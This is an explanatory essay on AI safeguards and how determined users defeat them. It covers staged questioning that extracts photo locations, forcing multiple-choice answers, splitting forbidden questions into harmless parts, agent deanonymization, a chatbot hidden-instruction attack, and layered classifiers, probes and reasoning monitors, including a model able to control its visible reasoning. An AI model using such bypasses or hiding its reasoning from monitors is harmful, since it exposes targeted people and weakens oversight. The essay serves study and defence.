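# Jailbreak-resistant AI safeguards and what they are worth when determined users can defeat them

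## What safeguards suppress and what a jailbreak recovers

A safeguard is a measure that stops an AI model from giving certain information or help, even to someone who tries to get it. Companies build safeguards into chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to keep them from explaining how to make a weapon or break into a computer network, or from giving a stranger the name or home address of someone in a photograph. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards.

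Suppose someone uploads an uncaptioned photograph of a political protest to a chatbot and asks where it was taken. The chatbot replies that the picture is sensitive and that it cannot name the place. The user then asks the same chatbot about the same photograph in smaller steps over several turns, and gets the name of the square.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that read both images and text on 1,200 real photographs. Annotators decided how much location detail an answer about each photograph should reveal. For some, they wanted no location at all, or at most something vaguer than a country. OpenAI's o3 (2025) revealed more than that on 72% of those photographs when asked outright and on 99% when asked in stages, so asking in stages worked on nearly all the photographs where asking outright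 had not. Across the whole set, about three in ten of the staged answers were within a kilometre of the true location.

Without being told, o3 inferred where the photographs came from. A conclusion like this, which a model draws about a person from clues, is called a sensitive inference. It can also concern identity, health or beliefs, as when a model guesses a stranger's illness from their posts. The clues can be slight, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, and the picture can look entirely innocent to the person who shares it.

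Developers have restricted such answers for years. In OpenAI's internal tests, the version of GPT-4 that could read images refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person, according to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). Location was a smaller worry then because the model could seldom narrow it down further than the city. By the time o3 arrived, heise online was asking in *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* whether users could find strangers' home addresses. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that training makes the company's models reject requests for private or sensitive information.

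### Suppression and removal

A safeguard can keep a model from giving an answer either by suppression, which stops the model from producing information it still has, or by removal, which changes the model so that it can no longer produce the information. The common safeguards use suppression.

One safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. A model first learns its abilities from an enormous amount of text. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, explains that the developer then shows the model thousands of requests it should not answer, and it learns to recognise similar ones. This second round of training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves what it learned earlier, such as chemistry and geography, mostly intact.

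The other common safeguard is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety document for the company's image generator, describes classifiers that check the text of a request before the image is generated, any pictures the user has uploaded, and the finished image before the user sees it. A classifier doesn't change the main model, so it can suppress the model's capabilities but not remove them.

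Models that refuse to say where a photograph was taken can still reveal a good deal about the location. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to locate photographs and examined the refusals. The models still generated an average of more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per query while refusing. Over 94% of the refusals described the telling details of the scene and left out only the coordinates, which someone who knows the region might not need. With a jailbreak, both models answered every query in this test, with an average error of about 20 km. An error of that size is more useful for identifying a city than a specific address, though a few large misses could have inflated the average. In the paper's larger experiments, the response rate with a jailbreak was above 80% but not always 100%.

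Evidence from weapons-related questions supports the same conclusion. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models 3,668 test questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, once in open-ended form and once as multiple choice. The models refused some of the open-ended questions, one of them far more often than the other. They refused almost none of the multiple-choice versions, and they chose the right option about as often on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. In both models, the refusal signal built up gradually across the layers when the question was open-ended, while with multiple choice the model settled on a letter midway through the layers and the refusal never formed. These results are hard to explain if refusal training had erased the knowledge, although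 picking one of four options is much easier than writing an answer, and a letter is no use to anyone building a weapon.

Research on the internals of models suggests why refusal can fail while the ability to answer remains. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one identifiable component, which they could switch off with little effect on the models' other abilities. That explanation now looks too simple for larger models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that in the larger Qwen3 models several components produce refusal together, and that disabling one of them is not enough to remove it. Either way, refusal is something added to the ability to answer.

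The usual caveat about safeguards is that determined users can still extract the information, because safeguards suppress it without removing it from the model. Removing it would prevent this, and researchers have made early attempts. But a jailbreak can recover only information the model has. In 2023, OpenAI's testers got GPT-4V to describe how to synthesize a dangerous drug, and OpenAI noted that such instructions could be inaccurate and full of errors. If they are, an attacker gains very little by getting past the refusal.

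### Jailbreaks, uplift and false positives

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour. For example, a phrasing that gets a model to name the town in a holiday picture may not work on a request about explosives. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) contrasts universal jailbreaks with one-off cases where a model says something toxic. He is concerned about techniques that keep producing accurate answers, because carrying out a harmful process takes many exchanges with the model.

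Resistance to universal jailbreaks matters more for preventing weapons development than for protecting privacy. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little help. But a narrow jailbreak can be enough for a stalker who wants to infer one sensitive fact about the person in a photograph. A safeguard that resists universal jailbreaks well may still protect that person badly.

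The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which it gets a harmful answer. In 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. The Spokesman-Review reports that their requests for misinformation succeeded every time against chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time against models from Google and OpenAI. The attack success rate does not measure whether the answers were correct or whether a beginner could have used them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes the same limitation in its own compliance figures.

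Uplift, which is what the model's help adds to what the attacker could do without it, comes closer to what matters. In one of the institute's studies, people with no scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with the help of leading AI models and some with only the internet. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The comparison with the internet group makes this a measurement of uplift and not just of the models' ability. The result covers only writing a protocol, which is still some way short of carrying one out.

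Safeguards also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Yang and colleagues give the example of a tourist photo taken in front of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas, where the model declines to name the place because a person is prominent in the photo. In a more serious case, blind and partially sighted users in the 2023 trial of GPT-4V repeatedly asked for descriptions of the people around them, which sighted people get by looking. OpenAI planned to allow descriptions of faces but keep withholding names.

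It is difficult to reduce one kind of error without adding to the other. When Chen and colleagues gave a Llama model a fixed written privacy policy to follow, it revealed too much on 24% of photographs, down from 41%, and too little on 41%, up from 21%. (Revealing too little includes giving answers that are too vague, so the category is broader than false positives.) A developer could stop every leak by refusing every question about a photograph, but few people would want that product.

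### Three kinds of user

Whether a safeguard works depends heavily on who is asking. A curious user asks once, perhaps about a neighbour's holiday picture or out of a vague interest in something dangerous, and gives up if refused. Even a weak safeguard is enough to stop this person if the model refuses, but often it doesn't. Asked directly, with no jailbreak, GPT-5 disclosed too much on 84% of the photographs for which Yang and colleagues' annotators thought the model should give no location, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 20%.

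Some determined users, meaning people willing to spend time, money or skill on getting past a refusal, have little skill and rely mostly on time. They rephrase and try again, or look for a method that somebody else has published. The location tests suggest that persistence can be enough. Staged questioning got past o3's refusals on 99% of the sensitive photographs, while a specialised attack from the research literature did so on only 19%. It would be a mistake to assume the same for weapons, where the best-defended systems have classifiers that screen for such requests, and where the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own specialists to develop a working attack. But a novice can also use an attack that is already circulating. The Spokesman-Review reports that some methods spread freely online, while others stay private because their discoverers want to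 use them before the companies close the gap.

Experts with time and money can invent new jailbreaks when the known ones stop working. Government testers can do this, and presumably so can some state-backed hacking groups. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have improved, and he thinks the field is a long way from being able to stop dedicated adversaries.

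Skill at jailbreaking a model is separate from skill at using its answer. A trained virologist may be unable to get past a classifier that a teenager with no laboratory skills can defeat. If the answer is a home address, the user needs no further skill to use it.

### Suggestions, or barriers with a price

The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, which raises the question of what safeguards achieve.

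One view is that safeguards are worth little when determined users can defeat them. The Spokesman-Review's article calls many guardrails "more like suggestions than barriers". Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by changing little more than the literary style of their requests. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs a company that secures AI systems, told the reporters, "Determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort." Once one skilled person publishes a jailbreak, thousands of others can use it. A user who fails to jailbreak a commercial chatbot can use ready-made tools to strip the refusals from an open model, whose software anyone may copy and alter. On this view, safeguards mostly stop people who were never going to do any harm, and they inconvenience legitimate users.

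The other answer is that safeguards are useful because they take effort to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute concedes that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but its experts need hours of specialised work to defeat some systems and only minutes to defeat others. Strong protection on the most capable models also delays the point at which a dangerous ability becomes easily and widely available. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer, because it gives governments and defenders time to prepare. Developers add that refusals are only one layer of protection. Anthropic told the reporters that bypassing one of its protections does not bypass the others. Its monitoring did catch Chinese state-sponsored hackers who were using Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, although its safeguards had not stopped them from using it in the first place.

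The two camps agree on most of the facts, but they have different attackers in mind and make different guesses about what those attackers would do if the model refused. The difficulty of getting past a commercial safeguard hardly matters if a free open model gives an equally good answer, but a few extra hours of expert work might deter many people if no alternative is nearly as good.

The case for safeguards that take effort to defeat also relies on the examples of biological weapons and cyberattacks, where an attack takes many steps and defenders can make use of a delay. The value of a delay is less clear for a person whose old photographs are already online and whose address a model could give in a single answer.

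## How safeguards on inferences about people are bypassed

A model that can answer questions about a photograph or a page of text can also answer questions about the person who took or wrote it. Developers train their models to refuse some of those questions. The value of these refusals depends partly on how much the models could infer about people if they didn't refuse.

### What models can infer

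Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all from forums where people tend to mention personal details. The researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could tell about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of birth and current location. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for the same facts.

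GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95% of the time. It was nearly always right about sex and was right about location in 86% of cases, but about income in only 62.5%. Unlike the models, the researchers could see which forum a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They estimated that the model cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

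The clues can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting to make a hook turn, and GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre.

The researchers assigned the labels by reading the text themselves, so the 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, not exactly how often it was right about the person. This difference matters less for privacy than it seems. Careful readers could always draw these conclusions, but few people could afford to hire one for every account on a forum.

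Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent, meaning a model that can search the web and work through several steps by itself, could get from a list of someone's attributes to their name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the names, handles and links, and asked the agent to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52% of them.

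Lermen and colleagues warn that these people, who had never tried to hide, are much easier to find than most users of pseudonyms. The same agent did worse on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It named 9 of 33 scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could verify, got two wrong, and refused or gave up on the other 22.

The paper also describes a cheaper method for matching accounts in bulk. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique adapted to the same task. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to lower cost rather than superhuman insight, because the models rely on the same signals a skilled investigator would notice.

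The newest figures come from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026), which generated 822 fictional interviews around the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. It removed the names and asked 15 model configurations to identify each person. The five best configurations succeeded on 47% to 48% of the interviews, and two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

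The models' stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. For the six strongest configurations with web search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names marked as high confidence. Someone unmasking people in bulk could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking any of them. The remaining errors also harm people, because a confident wrong answer attributes somebody else's words to a stranger.

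Identifying people from real interviews is much harder. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released and could verify a match for only 43 of them, or 3.4%. Some correct matches may have gone unverified, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true names. But everyone in the AgentDoxx set had a public web page, and many people don't, so the 48% is best read as the risk to someone with a visible career who talks about it in detail.

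Models have also become better at working out where photographs were taken. GPT-4V made city-level guesses in 2023, and in 2026 Yang and colleagues sometimes got answers within a kilometre. Researchers now build agents specifically for this task. *GEO-Detective* (2025) presents one and ends by calling for stronger privacy defences. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark for the same skill, lists stalking and targeted harassment among the possible misuses, but it leaves teaching models when to decline to give a precise location to future research.

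### Which inferences developers suppress

When OpenAI launched GPT-4V, it trained the model to refuse three kinds of request about people in pictures. The first was to identify them, which included judging whether two photographs show the same person. The second was to infer sensitive traits, such as age and race. The third was to make what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions the picture can't support, such as who looks more dangerous or what job a woman does. After this training, the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference in OpenAI's internal tests.

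Ungrounded inferences, such as guessing a stranger's character from her face, are harmful because they are probably prejudice. They are easy to confuse with the sensitive inferences that worry privacy researchers, such as guessing her home town from the tram behind her, which are harmful because they are probably correct. A model could therefore refuse every ungrounded inference and still reveal a lot of private information.

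OpenAI later extended the rule on identity to voices. According to the GPT-4o system card, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' rules, the company trained GPT-4o not to identify speakers by voice. The model may still name the source of a famous quotation. If a stranger recites the Gettysburg Address, it can answer "Abraham Lincoln", but if a celebrity reads a random sentence, it should decline to name the speaker.

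In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published refusal rates for its o3 and o4-mini models alongside those of the older o1. The company tested both ordinary requests and adversarial ones written to get around a refusal.

| Model | Identifying a person: ordinary | Identifying a person: adversarial | Ungrounded inference: ordinary | Ungrounded inference: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 77% | 95% | 82% |
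| o4-mini | 100% | 88% | 95% | 81% |
| o3 | 100% | 95% | 99% | 92% |

These results are good when a user asks only once, but a 5% failure rate offers less protection if the user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who made 14 attempts would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the number needed for even odds could be well above or below 14.

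The location of a photograph falls into neither category, and o3 did far worse at protecting it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, o3 revealed too much about where most of the sensitive photographs were taken, even when they asked directly. It could still identify the street behind a person whose face it would not identify.

Identifying a face, the request that models are well defended against, is also something other tools can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* notes that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people, whose pictures it had often seen in training, but was far less capable than dedicated face-search systems such as Clearview AI and PimEyes. A stalker with a clear photograph of a face therefore lost little when OpenAI's model refused to identify it. A refusal to work out where a photograph of a balcony was taken would have hindered him more.

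Safeguards have been weakest for inferences drawn from text. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that Meta's models refused none of their requests to profile Reddit users, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Even Google's figure may overstate its protection against profiling, because many of the refusals were for comments about subjects like domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter.

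Three years later, refusals were still rare in tests by Wen and Li, who compared models on a subset of 143 interviews, each already solved by at least one configuration. Five configurations, running models from OpenAI, Google and two Chinese developers, named the right person in at least 95% of these interviews. The prompt openly asked for the person's identity, so refusals can't have stopped more than about one in twenty of these attempts.

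### Why the refusals are weak

A request to identify where a photograph was taken is not suspicious in itself, unlike a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. The sender may be sorting old holiday pictures, checking whether a news photograph shows the town named in its caption, or looking for a former partner who has moved away. All three requests could use the same words, and the last two might include the same picture.

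The third request is harmful because of the relationship between the person asking and the person in the picture. The model has only the picture and what the user tells it, so a stalker can claim to be the owner of the photograph or a worried relative, and the model can't check. Refusal training helps little when dangerous requests look just like ordinary ones.

The same skills also have many legitimate uses. When OpenAI sampled what early testers asked GPT-4V, about a fifth of the requests were for general descriptions and explanations of an image, including questions like "where is this?" and "who is this?" OpenAI described the ability to recognise a city as both useful to people searching for a place and a risk to people who don't want to be found. It left several questions open, including whether a model should identify Alan Turing from a photograph and whether blind users should get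 special treatment. Each exception makes the product more useful but also gives a determined user another pretext for a request.

AI agents can identify people without being asked to, so refusing requests for identification doesn't prevent every case. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which scattered clues, none of which identified anyone on its own, could be combined with public evidence. The agents sometimes linked the clues to a particular person even though the task was benign and nobody had asked for a name, and they did so more often when asked. On a classic test that involves matching anonymous Netflix ratings to their owners, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities from the sparsest data, compared with 56.0% for the conventional matching method.

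In other cases, the attacker is whoever set up the chatbot, and the user is the target. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out where its users lived, their age and their sex. Over 224 conversations, it guessed these correctly 59% of the time, although the simulated users were told not to reveal them. GPT-4 played both parts, so this is weak evidence about how real people would behave. But it does show a gap in safeguards that look only for suspicious users.

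Wen and Li tested whether a developer could protect people's privacy by instructing the model not to identify anyone in their 143 interviews. Across 12 configurations, the instruction cut average accuracy at identifying people from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than from any change to the interviews themselves. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from over 95% to zero, while GPT-5 Mini at its lowest setting barely changed and Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than before.

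Even among the models that obeyed, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person in detail, with an occupation, an employer or a field of research. One answer withheld the name of a research fellow in biochemical engineering but gave the fellow's two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which was enough for anyone to identify the fellow with a search engine. The refusals to locate photographs in *Hiding in Plain Sight* had the same weakness.

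In 37% of the cases where an agent's final answer withheld the name, the name had already appeared in the search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored zero under the privacy instruction but had retrieved the right person's name for 62% of the interviews. In a set-up like Wen and Li's, the person running the agent also supplies its search tool and can read the results, so the refusal hides the name only from people who read just the final answer.

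### Conclusions assembled from permitted answers

A user can also reach a forbidden conclusion by splitting a question the model refuses to answer into several smaller ones. The model may answer each of these without breaking its rules, and the user can then combine the answers.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that stopping attackers from drawing inferences from harmless answers is a different problem from resisting jailbreaks. They use "jailbreak" only for attacks that force a model to produce something it should not say. An attacker who relies on inference also gets past the safeguard, but no single output is a failure, so an attack success rate would miss the attack.

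They propose measuring what the attacker learns. Suppose there is one true answer that the attacker should not have. Let *p-before* be the probability the attacker gives to that answer before talking to the model, and *p-after* the probability afterwards. The leaked information is then

*leak = p-after × log(p-after ÷ p-before)*

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's probability for the true answer has grown. In base 2, the result is in bits, and each doubling of the probability adds one bit before the weighting. Multiplying by *p-after* gives more weight to leaks that leave the attacker nearly certain. Without that weighting, going from 0.1% to 0.9% would count the same as going from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold increases. With it, the first leaks about 0.03 bits and the second about 2.9.

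Suppose one person in a city of a million writes anonymously online. A user asks a model who the writer is, and the model refuses to answer. But it does answer three questions about the posts: the writer's complaints about marking suggest a schoolteacher, one turn of phrase is typical of someone who grew up in Finland, and the bus route in one post serves the northern district.

In this hypothetical example, one resident in 100 is a teacher, one in 200 grew up in Finland, and one in ten lives in the northern district. These facts are independent of one another, and the user has no other way to choose among the people who fit.

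| What the user knows | People who fit | Chance of picking the right one | Total leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0 bits |
| Is also a teacher | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0007 bits |
| Also grew up in Finland | 50 | 2% | 0.29 bits |
| Also lives in the northern district | 5 | 20% | 3.5 bits |

Each clue alone fits at least 5,000 people, but together the clues fit only five. A staff list or a quick search could then identify the person.

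An answer that reveals the district, the third clue, leaks about 3.2 bits to someone who already has the other two clues. That is roughly 100,000 times as much as it would leak to someone who knew nothing else about the writer (about 0.00003 bits). If a safeguard judges each answer separately, there is no reason for it to block this one.

Real clues are rarely independent. If most of the city's Finns lived in the northern district, the last clue would rule out few people, and about 50 might remain. But a few clues can still identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite the best-known result of this kind, in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

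Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on hazardous knowledge rather than on inferences about people. They picked multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, and used the same filter to screen all of a guarded model's inputs and outputs. A smaller model attacked the guarded model, either by breaking each question into innocuous parts and combining the answers or by using a well-known automated jailbreak.

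On the biology questions, splitting the question leaked about twice as much as the jailbreak (0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another) and set off the filter less often. The advantage was less consistent in chemistry, where the difference in one of the two comparisons could have been due to chance. The tests used small models answering multiple-choice questions in 2024, so the direction of these differences matters more than their exact size.

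The closest evidence about people comes from the interviews with scientists that Anthropic published. In an earlier study that Lermen and colleagues describe, Li avoided the models' safeguards by splitting the search for a scientist into individually benign tasks, and identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues did not split the task and identified 9 of 33, about the same proportion. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scientists and agents, but it suggests that the refusals were too weak in this case for splitting to make much difference. Splitting would matter more if developers trained their models to refuse open requests for a name.

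Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that could in principle limit information leaks by sometimes returning a blank answer, more often when the worst-case leak is larger. They also prove that any safeguard with a guaranteed limit on leaks must withhold some useful answers from honest users.

Limiting leaks looks especially difficult for inferences about people. To work out how much an answer leaks, the developer has to know what the user already knows. The model might track the clues it has given out in one conversation, but the user can get others from a second chatbot, a search engine or knowing the person. Developers can list dangerous weapons topics in advance, but they cannot make a similar list for a million residents, when any of them might be the target and any detail, such as a bus route, might be the last clue the user needs.

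### Protecting the text instead

If the model can't be relied on to withhold what it infers about people, they might remove the clues from their writing before the model sees it. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can do this. The researchers showed 240 adults in the United States short comments, each of which allowed a language model to infer one fact about its writer. The participants first judged which of eight attributes the model could infer. The researchers then told them the right answer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference.

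People were poor at spotting which personal attribute a comment gave away. They were right 48% of the time, when guessing would have given 40%. More than 60% noticed when a comment gave away a location or a relationship status, but only 21% noticed when it gave away an occupation. Just 8% of participants got all four of their comments right.

The rewrites did little better, with only 28% stopping the model from inferring the attribute. When ChatGPT did the rewriting with the same information and a simple prompt, it succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it used placeholders and 12% when it made the details vaguer. These figures exclude comments in which it found nothing to change. The test was somewhat unfair to Rescriber, which its designers built to catch explicit details like names.

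Most participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. In one comment, a taxi driver said the people he drove around had respected him more since he turned 30. A participant changed the driving to giving people rides, and the model still guessed the occupation. ChatGPT removed the driving, but it failed on another comment, about a ghost in a Munich palace. It removed the palace's name but kept the executed monarch and ornate halls. A participant succeeded by changing the monarch to a man and the palace to a local ghost story.

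Wang and colleagues looked at 124 of the rewrites in more detail. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful, working in 37% of cases. Making the statement ambiguous worked in 71%, making a detail more general in 67%, and deleting it in 63%. These rates are all higher than they would be in ordinary use because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The figure for ambiguity comes from only about 14 rewrites.

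The 28% may also be optimistic, because the participants knew which attribute to hide. People writing ordinary posts aren't told when a post reveals their job. But people might try harder to hide their own secrets than they would when editing a stranger's comment in a paid survey.

Automated anonymisers have a mixed record against stronger models. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial anonymiser that removed every place name it could detect, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool helped most when a comment stated the fact outright. On the comments that human readers found hardest, GPT-4's accuracy across the attributes the tool covered fell by less than 8 percentage points.

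Models that can search the web make the problem worse because they can look up an unusual combination of ordinary facts. When Wen and Li masked names, places and organisations in their 143 interviews, average accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Also paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 45.9%.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, at 34.2%, and stopped every model from naming the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some of the reasoning models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, attributed the contradictions to transcription errors, and still named the right person. The method also adds false information to the interviews, which is a drawback for anyone who publishes them for their facts.

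Wen and Li took a more promising approach. They trained a small model to mark the passages that had helped the attacking models find people, and then deleted those passages. This reduced the attackers' average accuracy to 35.1% while changing less than 3% of the text. The small model was trained on the same kind of interviews and the same attackers used to test it, so it may do less well on other text or against other attackers.

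Rewriting may be even less useful against the company that runs the chatbot. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines whether a provider could identify who wrote a set of anonymous prompts, and finds that several rewriting tools made a negligible difference.

All of these methods also work only if someone applies them before the text is shared. People can reword a new post, but they can't change the copies others have already made of their posts from the past ten years, or what a colleague writes about them.

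## How layers of safeguards make jailbreaks harder

AI developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In both areas, a request to a well-defended chatbot must get past several safeguards, and each can catch some of what the others miss. Much of the evidence on how well this layering works comes from Anthropic, which tested its own products but often paid outsiders to attack them.

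### One request through the layers

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to help him make a restricted chemical. He scatters his question through a long, harmless-looking document and asks for the answer in code words. Seven layers of protection could stop him, though not every product has them all.

Access control comes first and determines which version of a model a user can reach. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is open to the public, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. Through vetting, the company learns who a customer is but not what the customer intends, and it knows far less about members of the public. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from both models in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real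 time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The other layers therefore have to rely mainly on what the user writes.

The model itself reads the whole document and may decline because of its refusal training, but this layer is weak against anyone who has disguised their request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) that jailbreaks of a model's own refusals are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers around it.

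A classifier also screens the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that in some Anthropic products the classifier checks everything the model reads, including files and search results. Developers can train it on known jailbreaks, so it may recognise a trick that works on the model. But it checks the request before the model answers, so it may not block a question if each piece looks harmless by itself.

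The model has to put the question back together to answer it, and monitors inside the system can detect this. One kind of monitor, a linear probe, uses the numbers that the model computes internally as it generates each token. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Code words may not help the attacker, because the probe doesn't use the text itself. Anthropic argues that these internal numbers are much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

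Another monitor can read the reasoning that many models write before answering, which users often don't see. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning may reveal that the model is complying even when the answer is encoded. The monitor fails if the reasoning leaves out the incriminating part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

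An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway. If the classifier reads only the answer, it may miss harmful content disguised with code words. A classifier that also reads the request can connect the code words with what they stand for. It can still miss an answer that is dangerous only when combined with others, like the answers to split questions that Glukhov and colleagues studied.

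If a classifier flags the exchange, the system may pass the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, it passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said it would inform users each time. The older model has its own safeguards and can't provide help beyond its own abilities. In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept sending the tasks to the older model. The fallback doesn't protect against requests that the classifiers fail to flag.

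Finally, the company can review its logs. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can't detect these attacks, so AISI recommends monitoring across requests. Once the company finds an attack, it can ban the account and train its classifiers on the new technique, but it can't take back an answer it has already given. Late detection is therefore most useful against someone who still has months of laboratory work ahead.

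### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share of requests that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same requests, because one disguise gets past every layer, then 10% get through and the second and third layers add nothing.

Most real systems probably fall between these extremes. The general rule is

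*P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses what the first missed) × P(third misses what both missed)*

The second and third terms are equal to the layers' ordinary miss rates only if the failures are independent.

| Chance that each later layer misses what got past the earlier ones | Share that gets past all three |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% (one disguise fools all three) | 10% |

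A few shared failures are enough to remove most of the benefit of layering. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests, and 2% of harmful requests use a disguise that fools all three. If failures on the remaining requests are independent, about 2.05% of harmful requests get past every layer, roughly 20 times as many as if all failures were independent. The disguise accounts for 97% of the requests that get through, so improving each layer's performance on other requests would hardly change the total.

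In practice, failures are correlated partly because attackers search for disguises that work and then reuse them. A 10% miss rate is an average over good and bad attempts. Once an attacker finds a disguise that gets past the whole system, its chance of working on the next request may be close to 100%.

The layers can also share weaknesses. Several read the same text, so a cipher that hides the meaning from one may hide it from the others. A developer may train them on the same examples or build them from closely related models. If the written rules used to produce those examples leave out a dangerous topic, every layer trained on the examples is likely to have the same gap.

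Cunningham and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap by comparing how the probe and two separate classifiers ranked about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The two classifiers' rankings agreed more closely with each other than the probe's ranking did with the better classifier's, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less computation. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so someone designing an attack to fool both the probe and the classifier might find more shared failures.

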